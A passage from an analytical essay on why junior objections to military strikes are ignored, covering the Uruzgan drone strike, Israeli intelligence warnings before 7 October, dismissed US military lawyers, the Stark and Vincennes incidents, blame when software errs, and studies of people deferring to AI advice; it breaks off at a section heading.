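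Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses the US Army's investigation to trace how those words changed. At 05:34 the screeners reported a possible weapon, and the pilot told the controller it was a possible rifle. Over the next four minutes the screeners reported at least one child and then two children beside one of the vehicles. The pilot passed this on as "two possible children". He later told the investigator that he used the word "possible" when the crew was unsure about a screener's call. This was honest about the crew's opinion, but it hid the fact that the screeners had qualified only the weapon. The controller heard the weapon and the children described as equally uncertain.

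At 05:40 the screeners reported that a man had helped a child into a vehicle. As the passengers got back in, the crew saw what they took for a scuffle in another vehicle, and at 05:41 the pilot, without consulting the screeners, told the controller about a "potential use of human shields". It is unclear whether the crew was reinterpreting the screeners' message. But a child in the convoy was a reason to doubt that it was an attacking force, and the talk of human shields made the presence of innocent people look like a sign of hostile intent.

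The crew also wanted better proof of children than of weapons. In the extract in Harper's (2017), the pilot said he had hoped to make out a rifle, and he explained the lack of visible weapons by saying the men hid them under their clothes. When the sensor operator heard about the child, he swore and demanded a still image. The crew in effect reversed the legal presumption of civilian status by expecting those with doubts to produce the evidence.

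The description of the convoy became more alarming as it was relayed beyond the people watching the video. The ground commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, using a label that meant his troops might soon be fighting, but the helicopter crews received a request for troops who were already fighting. The officer leading the helicopters radioed that he was responding to a report of two or three trucks with heavy weapons and 35 to 50 Taliban.

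The screeners could not stop the strike. Their commander in Florida doubled the staff at every position, but the additional screeners still reported through the same crew. The ground commander could have stopped it and did wait for some time, but hardly anyone in a position to question him was paying attention. At the special operations headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on duty was a captain with three weeks in the post and little training. The three more senior officers there were asleep. The director of the operations centre said that the situation met the criteria for waking him, but the captain didn't think it necessary, and he didn't contact the headquarters' lawyer either.

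The controller told the investigator that if the target had been a high-value individual, he could not have cleared the helicopters to attack without approval from a higher headquarters. That rule did not apply because the commander justified the strike as a response to an imminent threat. The junior controller was evidently prepared to refuse a superior when a written rule required it, which suggests that a similar rule for cases where children were reported might have helped more than another screener.

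Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force, and called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*. His report said the crew led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The pilot had mentioned possible children, and the controller had acknowledged this before repeating the plan to attack, so McHale's criticism seems to be about the overall impression the crew gave. Stars and Stripes reported that even after the strike, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the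 drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

The crew doubted the screeners because their reports did not match what the crew expected to see, and the crew controlled the radio. Nobody in the published exchanges dismisses the screeners for being junior, so these records are better evidence about the effect of the screeners' position in the communication chain than about the effect of their rank.

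### A warning called imaginary

The Israeli case reverses the error. The objector wanted the army to act on a threat, and a more senior officer preferred to wait.

More than a year before the attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, for a large attack. Press reports say that a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom they call V, repeatedly warned about the plan. She is apparently the same woman in each report. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* dates her first warning to 2022.

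According to The Jerusalem Post, she sent an email on 6 July 2023 titled "Death in the Kibbutz at all Costs". In it she described a long exercise that two companies of the Nukhba, a leading Hamas force, held in late May in front of several senior Hamas members. The fighters used jeeps and motorcycles and practised shooting down aircraft. The Jerusalem Post later reported that she also had evidence linking the exercise to the plan, because the fighters recited the Quran passage that opens the Jericho Wall document.

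A colonel replied that the scenario was "totally imaginative" and proposed waiting patiently. The Institute for Defense Analyses gives his rank as lieutenant colonel. According to The Times of Israel's *Intelligence commanders ignored soldiers' warnings Hamas was simulating major invasion*, he dismissed the scenario because he thought Hamas was boasting. The analyst answered, "I utterly refute that the scenario is imaginary," according to i24NEWS's *Israel dismissed intel about Hamas attack plan over a year ago*, which quotes The New York Times. Some colleagues supported her, and one reminded the others that a scenario that seemed imaginary had come true in 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel.

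The colonel could plausibly think Hamas was boasting, because armed groups do stage exercises for show. An earlier military assessment had also concluded that it was not yet possible to tell whether Hamas had fully accepted the plan. V.'s evidence showed that Hamas was rehearsing and improving, but not whether anyone had decided to attack, or when the attack would come. However, the colonel's explanation was also a claim about Hamas's intentions, and the published reports don't mention any evidence for it. Waiting would have been easier to defend if he had named an observation that would change his mind and told somebody to look for it.

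Shortly before the attack she tried again, emailing several officers, including the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division. She wrote that the sword was coming and that it was time to warn the people, according to The Jerusalem Post. She now argued that Hamas had heavily practised the plan and already had forces able to carry it out.

It's hard to tell how much V.'s rank mattered. Ynet reported testimony to an Israeli committee of inquiry that most senior officers who discussed Jericho Wall thought it described forces Hamas wanted to build, and that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted Hamas could carry it out. When a less experienced colleague also drew attention to the exercises, a senior commander answered, "These are fantasies." This fits the idea that senior officers discount junior ones, but a general who sent the same email might also have failed, because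 he would have contradicted the same belief. Rank had a clearer effect on who had to supply proof, since V. had to justify her reading in detail while the colonel could reject it with a one-line explanation.

### Lawyers who advise but cannot refuse

Military lawyers have more standing than a screener or a sergeant. Commanders are supposed to seek their opinion, and the lawyers can formally record that they consider an action illegal, but they cannot stop it. "Lawyers advise. Commanders decide," a former senior American defence official told CNN's Bertrand in *How the Pentagon sidelined lawyers while testing the legal limits*.

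In early 2025 the Army's top uniformed lawyer, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, questioned two policies unrelated to targeting. He was sceptical about using Texas National Guard soldiers for immigration enforcement, and the Pentagon's acting general counsel told him to stop meddling in state affairs, according to Bertrand's sources. His office then asked whether it was legal to fire large numbers of recently hired civilian staff, and the acting general counsel refused to discuss it. On 14 February a right-wing social media account accused Berger of defying the ban on diversity programmes, which the Army denied. A week later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Berger.

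Hegseth dismissed the Air Force's top lawyer, Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, at the same time. The Navy's top lawyer had already left, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), though some accounts count three dismissals. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice" and don't try to be roadblocks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* He came close to saying that he removed them for how they gave advice, or might give it. His remarks don't show that Berger's questions in January and February were the reason, since he had been criticising military lawyers for years.

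Hegseth also lowered the rank of these posts from three stars to two. The former official told Bertrand that a two-star general sits against the wall in high-level meetings and cannot attend some at all. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several top military lawyers warned against the torture of detainees, but their two-star rank often kept them out of meetings. Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, later pushed successfully for the third star so that these lawyers could give commanders independent advice.

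The best-known objection to a use of lethal force came before the American strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs. In August 2025 the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, reportedly warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and put the personnel involved at legal risk. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump's 'drug boat' strikes* cites an NBC report, whose sources named the lawyer as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher and said more senior officials ignored him. The first strike took place on 2 September.

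The Pentagon denies that this happened. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told The Independent that no Pentagon lawyer who knew of the operations, including those at Southern Command, had raised concerns about the legality of the strikes "conducted thus far" with any attorney in the chain of command. Read literally, his denial might not cover a warning given to a commander before the first strike. An earlier statement to Bertrand was broader, claiming that no lawyer involved had questioned the legality of the strikes. An anonymous official also said that nobody had dissented, according to a Washington Post story summarised by Just Security. The same story reported that government lawyers who raised concerns later lost their posts. Both claims can be true only if "dissent" means something narrower than raising a concern.

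According to Fox News, a senator has answered the criticism by saying that dozens of lawyers watched the strikes and saw the legal basis for them. Their presence is weak evidence that they could have stopped a strike. When The Intercept (2025) asked about the legal advice behind the September strike, a Special Operations Command spokeswoman said that the admiral in charge "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision", which does not make clear whether he followed the advice.

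Most of these lawyers also began reviewing strikes after the Justice Department had concluded that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Pentagon lawyers now defer to that opinion, according to Bertrand. A lawyer reviewing an individual strike could still question whether the boat belonged to a cartel, but had little opportunity to question whether the law of war applied. The Israeli analysts who reviewed Lavender's output were in a similar position after their army had accepted the system's error rate.

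PBS News Hour reported that more officers involved in planning the boat strikes were calling The Orders Project, an outside service that gives military personnel free legal advice. Lawyers in the lower ranks have even less protection from the commanders they advise. Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from guarding against misuse of the military.

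### Developments in 2026

In March 2026, shortly after the war with Iran began, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless" review of the armed forces' legal offices. His reason, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*, was that bloated offices kept lawyers away from commanders in the field who had seconds or minutes to decide. If the review moves lawyers closer to those commanders, their objections could have a better chance of arriving in time, though it is less certain that the lawyers would raise them.

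After disbanding an independent panel that reported to Congress, Hegseth created one in May to examine the whole military legal system and report to him. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, objected that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions (Military Times, *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system*, 2026). In June a Senate measure called for an investigation into the use of about 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and prosecutors (Ioanes, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, 2026).

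Southern Command paused the boat strikes in late June to evaluate its strike procedures and help Venezuela after an earthquake, according to an inspector general's report described in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. It resumed them in August with new guidance meant to improve the identification of boats. By September a UN investigator had counted 68 strikes. The new guidance suggests that someone in the command thought identification could be better, but the command would not describe the changes or say whether concern about innocent victims had prompted them. An internal objection may have had some effect, or the review may have been routine.

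### What objecting cost

The best-documented consequence of objecting is being ignored or overruled. Dismissal and exclusion from meetings have also been reported, but the reasons are usually disputed or unstated. The table separates what has been reported from what outsiders have to infer.

| Objector | Reported treatment | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Video screeners, Uruzgan | The crew disbelieved them and weakened their report | That higher rank would have made the crew listen |
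| V., Unit 8200 | An officer rejected her warning, and later ones also failed | That he rejected it because of her rank |
| Berger, US Army | The general counsel's office rebuffed him, and Hegseth dismissed him | That the dismissal punished particular objections |
| Meagher, Southern Command | Senior officials ignored him, according to NBC's sources; the Pentagon denies that its lawyers raised concerns | That the objection affected his career |
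| Pentagon's top international lawyer | Left out of discussions of the boat strikes, according to former officials, and due to move to NATO | That the move was a punishment |

Early departures are the weakest evidence. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, left in December 2025 after about a year in a job that usually lasts three years. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the top lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced in July 2026 that he would retire nearly a year early. He told Rutledge, in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, that he was leaving for personal reasons after two years of living apart from his wife, and nothing in the article contradicts him.

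But an officer who left in protest might look exactly the same. Bertrand and Cohen reported in *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire* that Widmar himself had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in November 2025 that a commander who receives an unlawful order should ask to retire rather than resign in protest or provoke a dismissal. This advice protects the military from looking partisan, but if an officer follows it, the next person to receive the order may not know that anyone refused.

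The dismissals may matter mainly because they discourage objections. Two serving military lawyers told Bertrand that they were more nervous about giving independent opinions because they feared losing their jobs. Another said that no military lawyer was trying to "rock the boat or get noticed". These are a few anonymous people out of thousands, and not all their colleagues share the concern. One Navy lawyer described an opposing risk, that a future administration might examine what today's lawyers approved. A lawyer worried about that has a reason to put an objection in writing, even if a commander will overrule it.

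General Francis Donovan, Holsey's permanent successor, described a safer course at his confirmation hearing in January 2026. When a senator asked about questioning illegal orders, he said that if a task was unclear, he asked his headquarters to clarify it and later gave them his thoughts, according to Military Times' *Senate approves Donovan as US Southern Command head* (2026). An analyst could similarly ask what evidence supports a target without declaring that it is wrong. Asking is less risky for the analyst than making an accusation, but a question is also easier to answer with a reassurance.

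### The objections nobody investigates

Like the Minab remark, these objections came to light because something went wrong or because somebody talked to a reporter, so they don't show how often objections fail. Suppose subordinates object 100 times and their superiors accept 80 of the objections. Of the 20 they reject, 15 are mistaken and nothing comes of them. Five are correct, and rejecting one of those leads to a disaster large enough for an inquiry. The public then learns of only one objection, a correct one that a superior rejected.

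Among the missing cases, accepted objections would show that juniors can sometimes prevail, and rejected objections that proved mistaken would show that superiors are sometimes right to overrule them. The mistaken objections matter particularly for V., because nobody has published how many equally confident warnings reached the same officers and proved wrong.

The Uruzgan file contains a little of this missing evidence. At 05:31, before the screeners reported any children, the commander of an AC-130 gunship above the convoy warned that he was low on fuel and would soon have to leave unless he was ordered to fire. The ground commander thought the vehicles were still too far away and decided to wait, and the gunship left without firing. That decision is on record only because helicopters attacked the same vehicles later that morning.

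## Disciplinary records and experiments on blame

If a reviewer's superiors punish missed threats more heavily than wrongful strikes, she has a reason to approve targets she doubts, even in a force that never punishes anyone for objecting. Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, less than 14 months apart, seem to show which mistake is punished more heavily.

### Stark and Vincennes

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol, and killed 37 of the crew. The crew had been tracking the fighter on radar but never fired a weapon. According to the investigation report, which the US Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out, the officer directing the ship's weapons gave little or no credence to the possibility of an attack. He and his colleagues were collecting data for a routine report on the aircraft. The weapons control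 post was empty, a technician had left on personal business, and the captain, Glenn Brindel, had gone to his cabin.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. He recommended a court-martial for Brindel, but Admiral Frank Kelso, the fleet commander, chose letters of reprimand instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won’t Be Court-Martialed* reports that Brindel had to retire at a lower rank, which cost him more than $100,000 in pension, and that the weapons officer resigned without a pension after about eight years. The second-in-command received a milder letter of admonition and could stay in the Navy. An unnamed navy officer told Stars and Stripes (1987) that a formal letter of reprimand amounts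 to telling an officer that his career is over.

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. During a gunfight with small Iranian boats, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and ships by radar and controls the missiles, held correct data about the airliner. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed". He thought the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

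The crew first misidentified the airliner. A sailor briefly received a military identification code, which may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He attached it to the airliner and announced an Iranian F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the identification. A few minutes later another sailor reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed this on to him as fact. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's console would have revealed the mistake, according to the US Department of Defense. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude as it changed.

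Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist disagreed and censured one officer in a letter meant to stay private. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct and argued that publicity had made a private letter impossible, so Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the censure withdrawn. Crowe wrote that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". When Rogers gave up command in 1989, he received the Legion of Merit for his performance as commanding officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Reassigned to Shore Duty* (1989).

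Crowe placed the burden of proof on anyone who thought the aircraft was civilian. He wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect a connection with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". He added that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have kept its initial label of "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Under local directives, crews gave a similar label to everything that took off from Iran, and Crist ordered a correction after the shootdown. So the officer who suggested the aircraft was a commercial flight was arguing against a standing rule as well as his colleagues.

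A captain who compared the two outcomes might well conclude that firing was safer for his career. Rogers certainly had the earlier attack in mind, since Fogarty listed "the Stark incident" among the reasons for Rogers's decision. But it's unclear which part of that incident influenced him. He knew that 37 sailors had died and that the Navy had punished their officers. The military had also revised his rules of engagement because of the attack, and the revised rules emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at.

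The two cases can't prove that the Navy punishes missed threats more heavily, because they differ in too many other ways. Kelso punished officers who had left their ship unready to fight, and a captain who had manned every post and still misjudged the fighter might have kept his career. Rogers had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. The attack on Stark killed American sailors, while the airliner was a foreign flight carrying passengers, and this difference could have affected how the officers were treated, whichever kind of mistake they had made.

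Even the dismissed captain and the decorated one were treated less differently than it seems. The Navy had told Brindel months before the attack that he would leave Stark in June, and had already named his replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Rogers's medal covered his whole two years in command, although the citation mentioned that morning's gunfight and praised his "logical judgment", according to a news report reposted by The Lockerbie Case (2015).

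Other officials might also have judged Rogers more harshly on the same facts. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters when it opened fire on the boats, and the admiral who gave permission did not know this. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that the crew of at least one other American ship nearby correctly interpreted the same information about the airliner.

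### Kunduz

The Pentagon did discipline 16 service members after a later wrongful strike. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon suspended one officer from command and sent him out of the country, reprimanded seven people by letter, sent six for counselling and ordered two to retrain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). The Associated Press' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016) reports that one of the 16 was a general and that a reprimand or suspension can effectively end a military career.

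The Pentagon disciplined five times as many people for Kunduz as the Navy did for the Stark, and neither case led to a court-martial. Many people still considered the Kunduz penalties light. The commander of American forces in Afghanistan had concluded that some of those involved failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, according to a summary memo from US Central Command (CENTCOM). BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing* reports that Médecins Sans Frontières called the punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction. In *Afghan Inquiry Slaps Wrists, Sidelines Justice*, Gossman wrote for Human Rights Watch that the victims' families would see purely administrative penalties as an injustice and an insult.

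Kunduz shows that a wrongful strike can damage careers, but not how likely that is. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and it does not appear to have announced any discipline over the school in Minab. A fair comparison would require listing wrongful strikes and missed threats of similar gravity, and recording what happened to each person who approved or refused a strike. The records of junior staff would be the most useful to a reviewer, because Brindel and Rogers were captains, and what happened to them is weak evidence of what would happen to an analyst who forwards a folder.

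### Who takes the blame when software is involved

In the cases so far, people made most of the mistakes. When software contributes to a mistake, blame may still fall on whoever was closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people may hold an operator responsible for the behaviour of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology.

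Elish's first full example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that helped cool the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and the cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level they needed, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

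Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish agrees that the operators made matters worse. But the control room's designers had given them misleading information, and the plant's managers had put up with the clogging for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. She also discusses the safety driver of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver was supposed to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter when Elish wrote.

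A targeting reviewer is in much the same position as that driver, because an organisation relies on her to catch a machine's mistakes. The military record only partly fits Elish's idea, though. After the Vincennes shootdown, navy leaders feared for the reputation of Aegis, but when Fogarty's findings leaked, the blame fell on the men operating it, according to Time. The display was part of the problem, as at Three Mile Island, since a system can work as designed and still be poorly designed. Crowe recommended changing the screens so that a captain could see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The sailors who misread the data were blamed in the official explanation but received no formal punishment.

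Brindel lost his career, and he blamed the equipment. He wrote that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", in a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. He also complained that the inquiry had not gone high enough. He may have been right about the radar, but his crew could have staffed the empty weapons post, so he is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. After Kunduz, General Joseph Votel attributed the strike to human errors "compounded by process and equipment failures", according to the Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack*, and the penalties extended well above the gunship's crew in the chain of command.

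So sometimes only the nearest human is punished, sometimes superiors are punished too, and sometimes nobody is. The last outcome may be the most worrying for whether reviewers reject targets, because a reviewer who expects to be blamed for a wrongful strike has a selfish reason to look for errors, even if the blame would be unfair. If she expects nobody to be blamed, her only reasons are professional pride and conscience. But fear of blame doesn't give her any evidence, and a frightened reviewer with only a score to go on may just reject whatever feels risky.

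### What mock jurors decided

Medicine offers a more controlled test of how people judge someone who disagrees with software. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions of the case, no software was involved. In others, software had either missed the abnormality too or detected it.

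The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in each version, but the software's result affected the verdict. AZmed, a radiology software company, gives the percentages:

| What the software did | Jurors who found the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Jurors who found the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Detected it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

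In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the software had correctly found could be worse for radiologists than missing it "with no AI in the first place". But when the researchers told jurors that half of the software's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. The jurors apparently accepted that someone might reasonably ignore such an unreliable alarm.

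An analyst who rejects a correct nomination is in a similar position to the radiologist whose software found the bleed. If she overlooked a rocket launcher in hours of drone footage before her unit had the software, there might have been no sign that anyone could have seen it. With the software, a log shows that the launcher was marked and that she dismissed it. A published error rate might protect her, as it protected the radiologist. The error rate that the Israeli army accepted for Lavender seems instead to have protected people who approved targets.

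The jurors judged only missed abnormalities, not cases in which a radiologist trusted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for surgery, which would be closer to a wrongful strike. The experiment therefore shows that disagreeing with software can increase blame for a miss, but it did not test whether people blame misses more than false alarms. A board of officers may also reason differently from civilians reading a short description of a hospital case.

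The same team then tested whether the radiologist's own conduct affected blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a similar case. Nearly 75 percent held the radiologist liable if he had examined the scan once, but only 53 percent did if he had examined it twice, even though the second look did not help the patient. If officers think as these participants did, an analyst who records that she checked the footage twice before rejecting a nomination will be less likely to be blamed than one who rejects it at a glance. Reviewers working at the pace reported from Gaza or Iran may not have time for a second check.

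### How unequal penalties change a decision

A hypothetical calculation shows how much penalties could affect a reviewer's decision. Suppose she thinks a nomination has probability *p* of being wrong. Her expected penalty is *W* for passing a wrong nomination and *M* for rejecting a right one, where each is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that she receives it. If she cares only about these penalties, she will reject the nomination when *pW* > (1 − *p*)*M*, or equivalently when *p* > *M* / (*M* + *W*).

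Suppose being blamed for a wrongful strike would do 60 units of damage to her career, but investigators would trace only 5 percent of such strikes to her. *W* is then 3. Being blamed for a missed threat would do only 30 units of damage, but it would happen 30 percent of the time, because an attack on her own side always leads to questions. *M* is then 9. Under the formula, she should reject a nomination only if she is more than 75 percent sure that it is wrong, even though the penalty for a wrongful strike is twice as severe.

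The table compares this case with two others. It assumes 100 nominations whose chances of being wrong are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so half of them are wrong. It also assumes that the reviewer estimates those chances accurately.

| Hypothetical case | *W* | *M* | Rejects if chance of error is above | Wrong nominations passed | Right nominations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost her the same | 9 | 9 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
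| Missed threats cost her more | 3 | 9 | 75% | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| Wrongful strikes cost her more | 27 | 9 | 25% | 3.1 | 28.1 |

The reviewer has the same evidence and skill in every row. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the farm building is now a home, she rejects the target in the first case and passes it in the second. The law protects a building when there is doubt, and there is clearly doubt about a building that is probably a home.

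The jurors' verdicts give a rough idea of how far disagreement with software might move the threshold. Suppose both mistakes would do equal damage to an analyst's career, and she has a 50 percent chance of being blamed for a wrongful strike. If her chance of being blamed for a missed threat rises from 50 to 72.9 percent because the software had flagged it, her threshold rises from 50 to about 59 percent. If the people judging her know that half of the software's alarms are false, it falls to about 49 percent. These estimates apply medical numbers to a military decision, so only the direction of the changes deserves much weight.

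Rejecting a target can burden the analyst whether or not she is right. She may have to write a rationale, face an impatient superior or find a replacement target. If each rejection adds a burden of 2 units in the first case, the threshold rises from 50 to 61 percent. This burden is probably easier to reduce than the others, since a commander can stop demanding more targets without changing any disciplinary rule.

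One reply is that reviewers care about more than their careers. A deliberate attack on civilians is a war crime, and a later administration might investigate it. Many people would also feel far worse about having helped kill a family than about receiving a reprimand. These concerns increase *W*. If they raise it from 3 units, as in the second case, to 27, as in the third, the reviewer rejects any nomination with more than a 25 percent chance of being wrong.

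This is a strong reply, because most officers presumably do not want to kill civilians. But conscience also increases *M*. A reviewer who clears a real rocket launcher as harmless may have to live with the deaths of people she knows in her own unit, and after 37 people died on the Stark, every captain in the Gulf could picture such deaths. It is hard to say in general which feeling is stronger. The legal risk is also remote in practice if people found to have broken the law of armed conflict receive reprimands and counselling, as they did after Kunduz.

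Rogers seems to have felt both pressures. He obtained permission to fire on the aircraft at 20 miles, and his adviser asked him to do so. But the crew had detected no signals from the kind of radar a fighter would use, so he waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. Fogarty took the delay as evidence that Rogers understood how serious the consequences could be. The aircraft climbed throughout the delay, but neither Rogers nor his adviser looked at the console that showed this.

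## Experiments on accepting and rejecting machine target advice

Penalties affect what a reviewer does after estimating how likely a nomination is to be wrong. A machine's advice may also change the estimate. Several research groups have tested this by asking people to identify something, having an adviser contradict them, and recording whether they change their answers. The results seem to conflict. Wrong advice from an AI rarely swayed American cadets identifying aircraft, but a robot giving random advice swayed most participants in a simulated drone exercise.

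### The West Point aircraft test

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape to decide whether each one was friendly or enemy. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten real trials that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft. In the harder trials, the researchers could hide one of the three features completely, so nobody could work out the answer by looking.

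After answering, a cadet usually received advice and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing testing, and whether its advice was right. In about one trial in nine, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood. Kahn and her co-authors compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

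The main results come from the five easier trials, where a careful person could verify the answer.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
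| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of these trials, so 3.9 percent of the total is roughly 8 percent of the trials in which a cadet received wrong advice. The predicted chances come from a statistical model of only the 870 wrong-advice trials across both groups, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. They are the better guide to how often wrong advice changed someone's answer.

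The figures of 44 and 45 percent may overstate how often people rejected correct advice, because Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch as having rejected it. This seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should produce about 524 trials. The table has 516, so the researchers can't have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

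One can estimate how often people rejected a correction they needed. The advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' trials. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, about 59 of those trials began with a wrong answer. They switched in 29, so they rejected the correction about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives about 380 wrong first answers and 78 switches, a rejection rate of around 80 percent. The real trials were harder than practice, so the cadets' rejection rate was probably somewhat higher than this estimate. Still, the cadets may have accepted needed corrections much more often than the public did, even though the two published rates are nearly identical. Kahn and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic in concluding that cadets were no readier than the public to accept good advice.

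A count of switches also leaves out mistakes that the person and the machine share. If a cadet mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI gave the same answer, the cadet had no reason to reconsider. Based on the practice scores, such shared mistakes would occur in about 23 percent of the trials with wrong advice, and in another 8 percent the cadet would switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Cadets would therefore end up with the AI's wrong answer in about three in ten of these trials. A targeting reviewer who makes the same mistake as the software will likewise approve a wrong nomination without deferring to the software.

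The cadets paid attention to what they heard about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, but it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent) or a human (6.1 percent). The public reacted significantly to neither. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables put switching about twice as high in both groups, but the cadets still switched much less.)

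Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since it is sensible to listen more to a thoroughly tested adviser. In the experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. One sentence about testing nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to switch, and they could not check the claim. The Israeli officers who heard that Lavender was right 90 percent of the time were in a similar position.

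### Whether training made the difference

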